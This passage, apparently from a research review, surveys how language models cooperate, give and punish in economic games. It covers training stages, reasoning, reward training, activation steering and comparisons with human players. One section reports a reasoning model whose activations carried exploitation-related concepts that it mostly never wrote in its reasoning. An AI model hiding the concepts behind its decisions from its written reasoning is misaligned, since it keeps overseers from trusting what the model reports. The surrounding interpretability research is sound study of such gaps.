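Developers train a language model in stages, and any stage could affect how it plays economic games. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, which includes stories about fairness, arguments about sharing and a large literature on these games. Post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then reward the answers that people or a scoring program prefer. For reasoning models, they also reward correct solutions to hard problems, which might teach a model to look for the option with the highest payoff.

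Comparing models from different companies can't show which stage of training shaped their choices. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Nano, but those two models differ in training text, size, post-training and reasoning. To isolate the effect of one stage, researchers need to compare versions of the same model from before and after it, or do the training themselves.

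### Before and after post-training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, used seven families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage: a base model after pretraining, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of one version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and asked for high long-run payoffs. This table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, in percent, averaged over four payoff settings:

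| Game | Cooperating means | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with three players | Paying to benefit the other two | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Public goods | Paying into a shared pot | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Shared resource | Taking little | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Paying for something everyone gets | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Joint project | Joining a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

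In these repeated games, the post-trained models cooperated less than the base models, although Gu, as well as Araujo and Uhlig, had guessed that training on human feedback makes models fairer or more generous.

Better understanding of the task probably explains some of the drop. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time, close to chance, whether a gift was worth 2.4 times its cost to the other two players or only 1.1 times. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and the instructions here were to earn points. A model could therefore cooperate less after post-training without caring any less about the other players. The base models weren't choosing purely at random, though, since they joined the joint project 87% of the time.

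Showing models a record of 40 rounds instead of 2 also lowered cooperation. Averaged over these five games and a trust game, the drop was about 1 percentage point for the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after preference or reward training. Liu and colleagues call this loss the memory curse, a name they take from the May 2026 paper. They suggest a feedback loop in which a model that stops cooperating after a defection gives its partner a defection to react to, and the pair gets stuck if neither goes back to cooperating.

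Each version creates its own history in these games, so Liu and colleagues also gave the two post-trained versions identical records from earlier public goods games. When another round was likely, showing the record rather than hiding it lowered contributions by 16 points after fine-tuning and by 22 points after the further training. When the prompt described the round as the last one, the drops were 16 and 12 points, respectively. Because contributions still fell when there were no later rounds to influence, the reaction fits reciprocity better than strategy. But the effect varied widely between model families, with a standard deviation of 32 points around the 12-point average drop in the last-round test. Hiding the record also made the prompt shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

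By contrast, in a public goods game with no history, the versions with preference or reward training contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the versions with only fine-tuning. This difference disappeared in repeated play. The guess about human feedback, which concerned one-round games, could therefore still be right, but Liu and colleagues didn't include the dictator or ultimatum game. Later training also doesn't always change cooperation in the same direction. In one model family with seven released stages, a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation again.

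### Models that reason before they choose

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among the group. Each player who contributes gets back only 50 points of their own doubled contribution, a loss of 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered contributions by 57.7%. In one trial with five reasoning steps, the last step was about allowing for uncertainty and maximising self-interest.

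The model's training was the same in all of these trials, so writing out reasoning can lower cooperation even in a model not trained to reason at length.

Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models in six games. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other reasoned first. Three of the games were about punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept. In the second, the model had given its partner 50 points, which were doubled in the transfer, and the partner had given nothing. The model could then pay to take 30 points from the partner. In the third, the model saw one player take points from another and could pay to take 30 points from the offender.

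Each table cell gives the result without reasoning, then with reasoning. The dictator gift and the lowest accepted ultimatum offer are percentages of the sum being split, and the other columns show the number of choices out of 100.

| Models | Dictator gift | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Lowest offer accepted | Punished own partner | Punished as onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
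| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 10, 7 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47, 30 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 9, 8 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49, 28 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 10, 22 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41, 32 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 20, 22 | 92, 74 | 97, 100 |
| Qwen3 30B, with extended thinking | 50, 10 | 100, 0 | 64, 0 | 28, 21 | 96, 57 | 100, 59 |

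The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair and every cooperation game, but the size of the drop varied a lot. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the most informative because each is a single model with its reasoning switched on or off, while GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 0% with reasoning on, while Claude's fell only from 100% to 96%.

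Punishment of a partner who gave nothing, the experiment's closest measure of negative reciprocity, fell in all five pairs. A dislike of being behind would also favour this punishment, since the partner has 200 points at that stage and the model has 50. The other two punishment games gave mixed results. With reasoning, the DeepSeek and Claude models demanded more as responders, by a small or large margin, and punished a little more often as onlookers.

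The order of the options may exaggerate these contrasts, because cooperating and punishing were always option A. A model that tends to pick the first option when it answers directly would look both cooperative and eager to punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash fits this pattern, choosing option A at least 96 times out of 100 in all four two-option games. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future work should shuffle the options. The bias can't fully explain the contrasts, because GPT-4o punished its own partner only 13 times, and reasoning also lowered gifts in the dictator game, which has no options to pick from.

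Groups with more reasoning models earned less. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. These totals seem to be gains over what a group would have had if no one contributed. The most a group can gain is 4,000 points, because each of its 40 chances to contribute can add 100. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o in the early rounds by contributing less. GPT-4o then cut its contributions, and o1 raised its own slightly. Both models were responding to the group, but they could have been reciprocating or following the majority.

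The pattern resembles one in a 2012 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more, although later human experiments have had mixed results. Li and Shirado think the models' version may come from the tasks developers use to train and test reasoning. Many of these resemble exams or board games, where success means beating others, so a model may learn to treat a game with shared gains as a contest. Li and Shirado didn't test this explanation. In an earlier preprint, they also suggested that the DeepSeek models' low cooperation might come from different training data or less training in prosocial values, but comparing models from different companies can't identify the cause.

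Open models show a similar drop in cooperation when they reason first. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen 2.5 models cooperated in every round when the prompt asked only for a move. When they reasoned step by step first, Llama almost never cooperated, and the two Qwen models cooperated in at most about 22% and 15% of rounds.

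### Training a model on game payoffs

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did the training themselves. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defected. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and gave both players' last moves. Each reward produced a different player:

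| Reward for each move | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points in that round | To defect |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting on a player who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To almost never break this rule |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, minus the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time and rarely break the rule |

The model that learned from its own points learned a poor strategy. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns about 1 point a round, while always cooperating earns 3. But the reward counted only the current round's points, and defecting earns more in any single round.

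The penalty discourages defecting on a cooperator but doesn't specify what to do after a defection, so it covers only half of a reciprocal strategy. To test whether the training generalized, Tennant and colleagues had the models play four other two-player games against an opponent that moved at random, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The rule-trained model still almost never defected on a cooperator, and it mostly defected after a defection, so its play looked reciprocal.

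The model trained on the combined points did less well. It cooperated in every game, even in one where both players get 4 points if they defect and only 1 if they cooperate. A model that valued the total would have defected there, so this one seems to have learned to pick the cooperative move instead.

Other tests suggest that the models partly learned which labels and positions to choose. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models kept choosing the same labels, which made the selfish model look moral. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model cooperated as often as it had defected before. When the prompt contained no payoffs, the models chose more randomly but still favoured the choices they had been trained to make. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the training and test games are too similar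 to prove that the moral lesson generalised.

The later *Pedagogical Games* reports that training effects carried over to much less similar tasks. After training only on numerical games, with no moral language, a model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited its ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games didn't carry over at all, which casts doubt on the idea that a model could learn good conduct in general by learning to reciprocate.

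Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a much larger model, GPT-4o, by having it imitate example answers. They worked out the best choices, and the reasoning behind them, for two imaginary players in the trust game, the ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. One player cares only about their own payoff. The other also asks, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put this second idea into a formula in 2013. In a simple form it is:

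U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if both players made this choice

The weight κ runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a fully Kantian one. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and κ = 0.6, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 1. This player cooperates either way, so it doesn't reciprocate. With κ = 0.4, the player does the reverse of reciprocating, because it defects on cooperators (3.4 against 3) and cooperates with defectors (1.2 against 1). Training a model to be moral in this sense could therefore make it less reciprocal.

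The two trained copies behaved differently in tasks very unlike the original games. Lu and colleagues asked them about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives. The selfish copy was less willing to buy such a car if its family might be inside, while the Kantian copy's answers did not depend on who the passengers were. In a pricing game between two firms, with prompts that stressed competition, the selfish copy charged the price that theory predicts for competing firms. The Kantian copy charged much less, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. Compared with those prompts, prompts that encouraged high prices raised all three models' prices, but the Kantian copy's rose least.

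The training carried over broadly, but the low prices are strange because two firms that charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price. The formula above would therefore push a Kantian firm towards higher prices, unless the firm also took its customers into account. The copy may have learned a general idea of decent conduct rather than the utility function that produced its training examples.

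### Features behind giving in one small model

Training experiments show what can change a model's choices, but not how the model produces them. The October 2026 version of *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, as it divides 100 dollars in the dictator game. The researchers gave it three prompts that differed by one word. It gave away an average of 46.4% as "a decision maker", 49.1% as "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". The researchers calculated each average from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, not from repeated answers.

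The word "generous" hardly changed anything. About 24 of the 27 points between the two personas come from the word "selfish".

Each of the model's 32 layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the generous and selfish prompts and subtracted one set from the other. The prompts differ in a single word, so the result should mostly reflect that word's effect.

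The raw difference is hard to interpret because each number is involved in many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate, simpler network, helps by learning to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable idea. The researchers looked for features that distinguished the two prompts and did so consistently across eight further prompt pairs, which used other sums of money and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept 2,048 features, 0.024% of the total.

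They then checked which words each feature makes more likely. Of the features they could link to a strategy, about two thirds promoted self-interested words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted fairness words such as "split" and "equal". Some promoted the answers themselves, such as "50" for one feature and "0" for another.

To test whether the features influence giving or just accompany it, the researchers used activation patching. When they ran the selfish prompt with the chosen features set to their values from the generous prompt, the model gave more. The reverse swap made it give less. Most of the effect came from 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning tasks than in quick judgements. Setting these to their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 points, over a third of the gap between the personas. Swapping the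 same number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by 0.6 points.

Patching needs a matching pair of prompts. A steering vector doesn't, because it combines the differences between the generous and selfish feature values into one direction that researchers can add to the activations under any prompt:

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

Here α is the strength of the steering and is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's α. Positive values steer the model towards the generous prompt and negative values towards the selfish one. As the sender in a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. The same vector also shifted its contributions to a public good, its gifts in dictator games where the gift grew or shrank in transfer, and its choices in both roles of the ultimatum game.

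These effects are large, but altruism may not explain all of them. Positive steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as an ultimatum responder, whereas an altruistic responder would accept less. In all of these games, the generous or fair answer is a larger number, so a direction that just pushes answers from 0 towards 50 would produce the same results.

The researchers tried to rule this out with three short arithmetic puzzles, and steering barely changed the answers. This is a weak control because each puzzle has one correct answer, unlike a dollar split. They also steered choices about risky investments and saving, which involve no second person, but treated these as related preferences, not controls. A better check would be to ask how much the model keeps, because steering towards altruism should then lower the number.

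Without steering, the model gave away nearly half of its money in the dictator game, where the recipient gets exactly the amount given, but it sent only a sixth when the money would triple and some might come back. Neither altruism nor trust explains this difference. The model's default giving seems to be specific to the dictator game, even though the steering vector affects several games.

The features come from persona prompts in one small model, so they may mainly represent what it means to act generously or selfishly when told to. The experiments covered only the sender's role in the trust game, so it is unknown whether the vector would change how much a receiver repays, which is where positive reciprocity would appear.

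### A cooperation signal that depends on two words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a simpler internal cause in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Through the first 24 of the 32 layers, defecting was the more likely answer in the prisoner's dilemma. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95% by the second-to-last layer, and the last layer cut it to 39%. Larger models had the same late rise but a smaller final drop. Llama 3 70B ended with an 82% probability of cooperating and Qwen 2.5 72B with 59%.

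They also found a single direction in the small model's activations that controls this choice. As they varied the activations' component along that direction, at one position in one layer, the model moved steadily from certain defection to almost certain cooperation.

The signal depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It persisted when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name of the game or rescaled the payoffs, but not when they replaced the two words with neutral labels. With neutral labels in 48 randomly generated games, none of the four models always cooperated in any of the dilemmas. So the signal is a real cause of the models' choices, but it looks more like a reaction to vocabulary than a preference about how to treat others.

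Some cooperation does not depend on those words. When Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R, all five of their models still cooperated after every round of mutual cooperation.

### Identifying a cooperator and then defecting

A reasoning model's written thinking can show when a choice takes shape. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, November 2026), a study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, followed a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of five simple programs, 50 times per program. The prompt showed the last ten rounds, gave a 70% chance of another round, and asked which action best served the model's long-run interest.

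The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: what kind of opponent is this, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability of each answer. This table compares the probabilities before any reasoning with those after all of it, in percent:

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Cooperates, before | Cooperates, after |
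|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 88 | 73 | 17 |
| Always defects | 91 | 96 | 66 | 6 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 26 | 68 | 13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 | 71 | 35 |

The fifth program, grim trigger, isn't in the table because the best move against it depends on whether the model has already defected.

Before reasoning, the model was inclined to cooperate about 70% of the time whatever the opponent was like, so this initial cooperation was hardly reciprocal. After reasoning, it cooperated twice as often with tit-for-tat, which retaliates, as with a program that always cooperates. A player who wanted to reward kindness would treat the program that always cooperates at least as well as tit-for-tat.

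In one game against a program that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. In round 14 of a game against the same program, it kept revising its view of the opponent until about the 34th sentence of its reasoning, when it identified the opponent correctly, and it turned to defection within about five more sentences. Across all the games against this program, the model's view of the opponent typically settled 40% of the way through its reasoning, and its choice settled only near the end. Removing individual sentences changed what the model predicted next, which suggests that at least some of the written reasoning affected the decision.

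Defecting is the correct answer to the question in the prompt, because this opponent never retaliates. GPT-4 also defected when Akata and colleagues told it that its opponent would defect only once. The result shows that the instruction to pursue the model's own interest outweighed anything like positive reciprocity.

The model's defections against tit-for-tat were a mistake, because with a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating earns an expected 10 points and always defecting earns about 7.3. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a program that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, it had identified the program correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. Defection that looks like a grudge in such a game can therefore result from misidentifying the opponent.

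The researchers also looked for ideas the model didn't write down, using a method that estimates which words its activations are making more likely. The method found words related to exploitation more often when the model played against the unconditional cooperator than against the constant defector. In about three quarters of the rounds where it found these words, the model never wrote them. The concepts may be part of the decision or just accompany it. The researchers suggest testing this by removing them from the activations, but have not yet done so.

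### Three tests of a disposition

A disposition is a tendency that holds across wordings and games and has a cause inside the model. Researchers can test each of these conditions separately. The behaviour should stay the same when only the wording changes. How a model plays one game should predict how it plays another. People meet this condition reasonably well, since those who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others. Researchers should also be able to change the behaviour by changing its cause inside the model.

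| Behaviour | Stable across wordings | Carries over to other games | Cause inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning cooperation, in Pal and colleagues' five models | Mostly, but a competitive instruction can end it | Not tested | Not tested |
| Not defecting on cooperators, in the Gemma 2 model of Tennant and colleagues | With new labels but not with swapped ones | Yes, to four similar games | Known training, but no feature identified |
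| Selfish or Kantian choices, in the GPT-4o copies of Lu and colleagues | Partly; prices still changed with the prompt | Yes, to pricing and questions about self-driving cars | Known training, but no feature identified |
| Giving more or less after steering, in Llama 3.1 8B | Partly; the features were consistent across eight further prompt pairs | Yes, though the generous answer was always a larger number | Yes |
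| Cooperating when the moves are called "Cooperate" and "Defect", in the models of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | No | No | Yes, in Llama 3 8B |

Models' ordinary behaviour does worst on stability. The last section described large changes caused by a persona's layout or a single added sentence. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, which shouldn't matter to a player with fixed preferences, also changes how often models cooperate, and by different amounts in different languages. Returning cooperation is the most stable behaviour in the table.

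The clearest cases of a tendency carrying over from one game to another come from models that researchers trained for that purpose. These cases show that training can produce such a tendency, but not that ordinary post-training does. Among models without this special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent in Li and Shirado's games. It gave away a good share as a dictator and nearly always cooperated in the other two cooperation games, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent, giving nearly half as a dictator but little as a sender.

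The evidence is strongest for internal causes, because researchers in two studies changed activations directly and saw the models' choices change. But both interventions raised or lowered giving or cooperation in general. Changing a feature for reciprocity would widen or narrow the gap between a model's responses to kind and unkind treatment, and neither study identified a feature that does this.

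## How closely the models match human players

Many of these studies compare a model's choices with people's, and some call the result human-like. A match between a model and people can mean at least four things:

- The model's average choice equals the human average.
- The model's choices vary as much as choices vary from one person to the next.
- When the game changes, the model's choices shift the way people's do.
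- The model makes the same choices as one particular person.

Suppose ten people each divide 100 dollars in the dictator game. Four give nothing, one gives 20, one gives 40, three give 50 and one gives 70. They give 28 on average, the usual human figure. A model that gives 28 every time matches that average, but none of the ten people gave 28, and their gifts differ from it by 24 dollars on average. The model also gives 28 when choices are fully anonymous, while people then give about half as much.

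A model that picks one of the ten human gifts at random would match both the average and the spread of human gifts, but its gifts would not change with anonymity. A model that gives 20 dollars more than the human average, with or without anonymity, would respond correctly to anonymity but fail in the other three ways.

### A test that favours typical choices

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), published in PNAS in 2024, is the best-known comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma and two other games, 30 times in each role. The human choices came from 88,595 people, mostly high-school and college students, who had played on an online platform for classroom experiments.

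One test compares a randomly drawn choice by the model with one by a human player, and the choice that is more common among people wins. A random person would win and lose equally often. GPT-4 won 45% of the comparisons, tied 24% and lost 31%, so it passed. GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%, so it failed.

The test rewards typical choices, and a typical choice need not match people in any of the four ways. In the invented group of ten, a model that always gave nothing would tie with the four people who gave nothing and beat the other six, even though its average is 28 dollars too low. The model that always gave 28 would lose every comparison. GPT-4 always offered half as the proposer in the ultimatum game, the most common human offer, so it never lost in that role. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can't lose if it always makes the most common human choice. They add that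 a judge who knew how such a model plays would always identify it.

GPT-4 matched people poorly in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in 92% of first rounds and people cooperated in 45%. It also lost 65% of its draws as the sender in the trust game, where it usually sent about half, while people tended to send much more or much less.

The distribution of human choices in these games generally had several peaks, which suggests that different groups of people play differently. GPT-4's choices were much more concentrated. Mei and colleagues don't consider this narrower spread a flaw, because all 30 answers came from one model.

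Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, asks whether a model is supposed to represent a typical person, the whole population, or a collection of characters that it can play on request. Mei and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that a model represents the whole population. They fit the idea of a collection of characters better, since a chatbot told to act as a mathematician accepted ultimatum offers as low as $1 out of $100, while one told to act as a legislator usually demanded $50.

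Choosing the right mix of characters is difficult. Horton's 2023 experiments needed 52% selfish, 32% efficiency-minded and 15% inequity-averse players to reproduce people's choices. Researchers can find such a mix only by fitting it to human data, so it is of limited use where none exist. The problem may be growing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models become more deterministic as they become more capable.

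### Replicating 121 games

Testing a model on many related games shows whether its choices change when people's do. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, using a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-round games against random opponents.

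In all of the games, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points and mutual defection earned each 5. The payoff for cooperating alone ranged from 0 to 10 and the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 15, giving 11 × 11 = 121 games. Only 25 are prisoner's dilemmas. In another 25, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues had three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) play each game 20 times. They used the standard system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and did not assign the models characters. The table compares the models' results with human results and with the Nash equilibrium. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and human cooperation rates in each game.

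| | Average cooperation | Typical error per game | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 18 points | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 25 points | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30 points | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 31 points | 0.78 |

The Nash equilibrium's average cooperation rate is the closest to people's, two points away, while Llama's is eight points away. But Llama is much better at predicting which games people cooperate in. Part of Llama's 18-point error on individual games is chance, because a rate measured over 20 plays typically differs from the true rate by about 11 points when the true rate is near 50%.

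Llama didn't need characters, but its choices looked almost random when the prompt simply asked for a letter. Cera Palatsi and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, told the model to compare the outcomes step by step, and had Qwen throw out most answers that contained faulty logic, a filter they did not apply to the human answers. They kept the versions of the prompt and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is the only sensible choice. People also cooperated most in those games, so some of the match comes from the tuning.

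The models also match the behavior of the population, not of individuals. The original researchers sorted their participants into types. About 30% cooperated only if a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector, 17% always cooperated, and 12% had no clear rule. The rest based their choices on either the best or the worst possible outcome. A cooperation rate of 50% in one game could come from such a mixture or from a single player who cooperates half the time. Cera Palatsi and colleagues aimed to reproduce the overall pattern and didn't try to imitate individual participants.

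The researchers then extended both varying payoffs to a range of 0 to 20, which added 320 games that people had not played in the original experiment. They publicly registered the design of a future human experiment to test the predictions, so that nobody can change it afterwards. Llama's main prediction is that people will mostly cooperate whenever a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector. When the lone defector earns more, it predicts that cooperation will fall as the defector's payoff rises, and will drop markedly once that payoff passes 10.

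The equilibrium predictions are sometimes quite different. Suppose two players each get 10 if both cooperate, 5 if both defect, and 20 if one cooperates and the other defects. If 60% of people cooperate, cooperating earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 on average, and defecting earns 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, so 60% is the equilibrium. Llama cooperates at a high rate in such games. The study's title is right about replicating human cooperation, but its claim about predicting it is premature because the study reports no human results for the new games.

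### Partners who stay and partners who change

Reciprocity depends on whether players meet again, since they can't otherwise repay each other. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested whether models respond to this. It is a small study from a secondary school in the United States, Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology. It compared five small open models with people who played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues.

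The 92 people who kept the same partner cooperated in 56.1% of rounds, and the 96 whose partners changed cooperated in 28.5%. Most of the models didn't show this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both. Gemma 7B fell slightly, from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-mini-MoE cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

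The design has several weaknesses besides having only one run of 100 rounds per model and condition. The move "Blue" always meant cooperating, and the prompt listed it first, so Qwen may have picked the first option 200 times. In the condition with changing partners, the partner did not actually change. Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would change, paired it with an agent that had no memory, and removed the history of earlier rounds. People who meet a series of strangers can notice that strangers often defect, which probably explains some of the drop in human cooperation, but the models could not learn this without the history.

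Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B behaved very differently in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study than in Gao and Raffo's. Qwen's choices in the former were close to the Nash equilibrium, so it presumably defected in most of the prisoner's dilemmas. One likely reason for the difference is the answer format. Gao and Raffo asked for a single letter, the format that gave near-random results for Llama in the other study. Also, one study used single rounds and the other 100 rounds. Gao and Raffo's result therefore shows that these models don't respond to the change of partners as people do when prompted this way, but they might under other conditions.

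According to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), both people and models cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma without a fixed end, but the models' response is exaggerated. The models cooperated notably more when the chance of another round was zero than when the prompt described a one-round game, even though the two games are equivalent. They seem to have reacted to the description of the game rather than the prospect of meeting again.

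### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the models earn no money. Mei and colleagues could only ask the chatbots how they would behave. Cera Palatsi and colleagues' prompt promised 10 euros per point, but no one paid the model, while the people in Barcelona had earned lottery tickets. This is a serious problem for conclusions about motives such as altruism, but it matters less for predicting how people behave, because an unpaid model can still accurately forecast what paid players will do.

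Another objection is that the models' training text included descriptions of the experiments. Cera Palatsi and colleagues saw signs of this when words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led the models to recall textbook games instead of working through the payoffs, so they removed those words. They argue that models can't have memorised results for games that people have never played, and that the three models behaved differently despite training on similar text. The second argument is weak, because models may memorise the same text to different degrees. The new games will answer the objection well only if people play them and Llama's predictions hold up.

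Liang argues that an economic theory's success in old games gives some reason to trust it in new ones, because its predictions follow from its assumptions. A language model's behaviour in a new game need not be consistent with its behaviour in earlier games, so even a model that matches human players very closely in 121 games could fail to match them in others.

The third objection is that Affonso compares the models' rates, from repeated games partly against fixed programs, with a 37% average for people who play the prisoner's dilemma once. He also writes that some models cooperate at rates that no representative human sample has sustained. But Montero-Porras and colleagues' participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 71.5% is about 34 points above Affonso's baseline but only 15 points above that of these participants. The 15-point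 gap isn't reliable either, because the payoffs and the number of rounds differ between the studies.

The choice of opponents affects people's cooperation rates too. In a ten-round game, a person who plays tit-for-tat would cooperate in every round with a program that always cooperates, but only in the first with a program that always defects. Their average cooperation rate could be anything from 10% to 100%, depending on how often they face each program.

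A mismatched human baseline undermines claims that a model is more or less cooperative than people, though models that faced the same opponents can still be compared with each other. To settle those claims, researchers need to have people play games with the same payoffs against the same programs, or start from games for which human data already exist, as Mei and colleagues and Cera Palatsi and colleagues did.

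### Should a model play as people do?

Researchers who use models in place of human participants need them to play like people. It is less clear that a model should play like people when it divides money or bargains on someone's behalf. People give less in dictator games than they say is appropriate, so a model that copied them perfectly would also give less than they consider appropriate.

In January 2026, Niszczota and Antoniou reported what people consider appropriate when a model acts for a person. In their dictator experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was to split 10 pounds in each of eleven ways, from giving nothing to giving everything. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that a language model had chosen it for a person. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others considered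 appropriate, which may differ from their own opinions.

Participants rated eight of the eleven splits lower when the model made them than when a person did, including every split that left the recipient with less than half. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating for giving 4 pounds fell the most, by 0.21. Niszczota and Antoniou reasonably conclude that a model should not be stingy, but the rating for an equal split also fell by 0.20, so much of the effect could come from a general dislike of having a machine decide. The differences are also small, since one step on the four-point rating scale is 0.67.

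In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. Their ratings were about the same whether a person or a model acting on a person's behalf rejected the offer. For low offers, the ratings also did not differ significantly between offers made by people and offers made by models. But participants rated it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if a model had made it.

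Niszczota and Antoniou's explanation is that an overly generous model is unfair to the person it acts for. By that standard, the small models that offered 60% or more in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games were too generous. This objection doesn't seem to apply in the dictator game, where people rated giving away all 10 pounds no worse when a model did it. The norm does, however, allow a model to be a much stricter responder than most models are.

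How people behave towards models is a separate question. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decisions. The partner was still a real person, who earned money based on the result.

| | When a person decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides for the partner |
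|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
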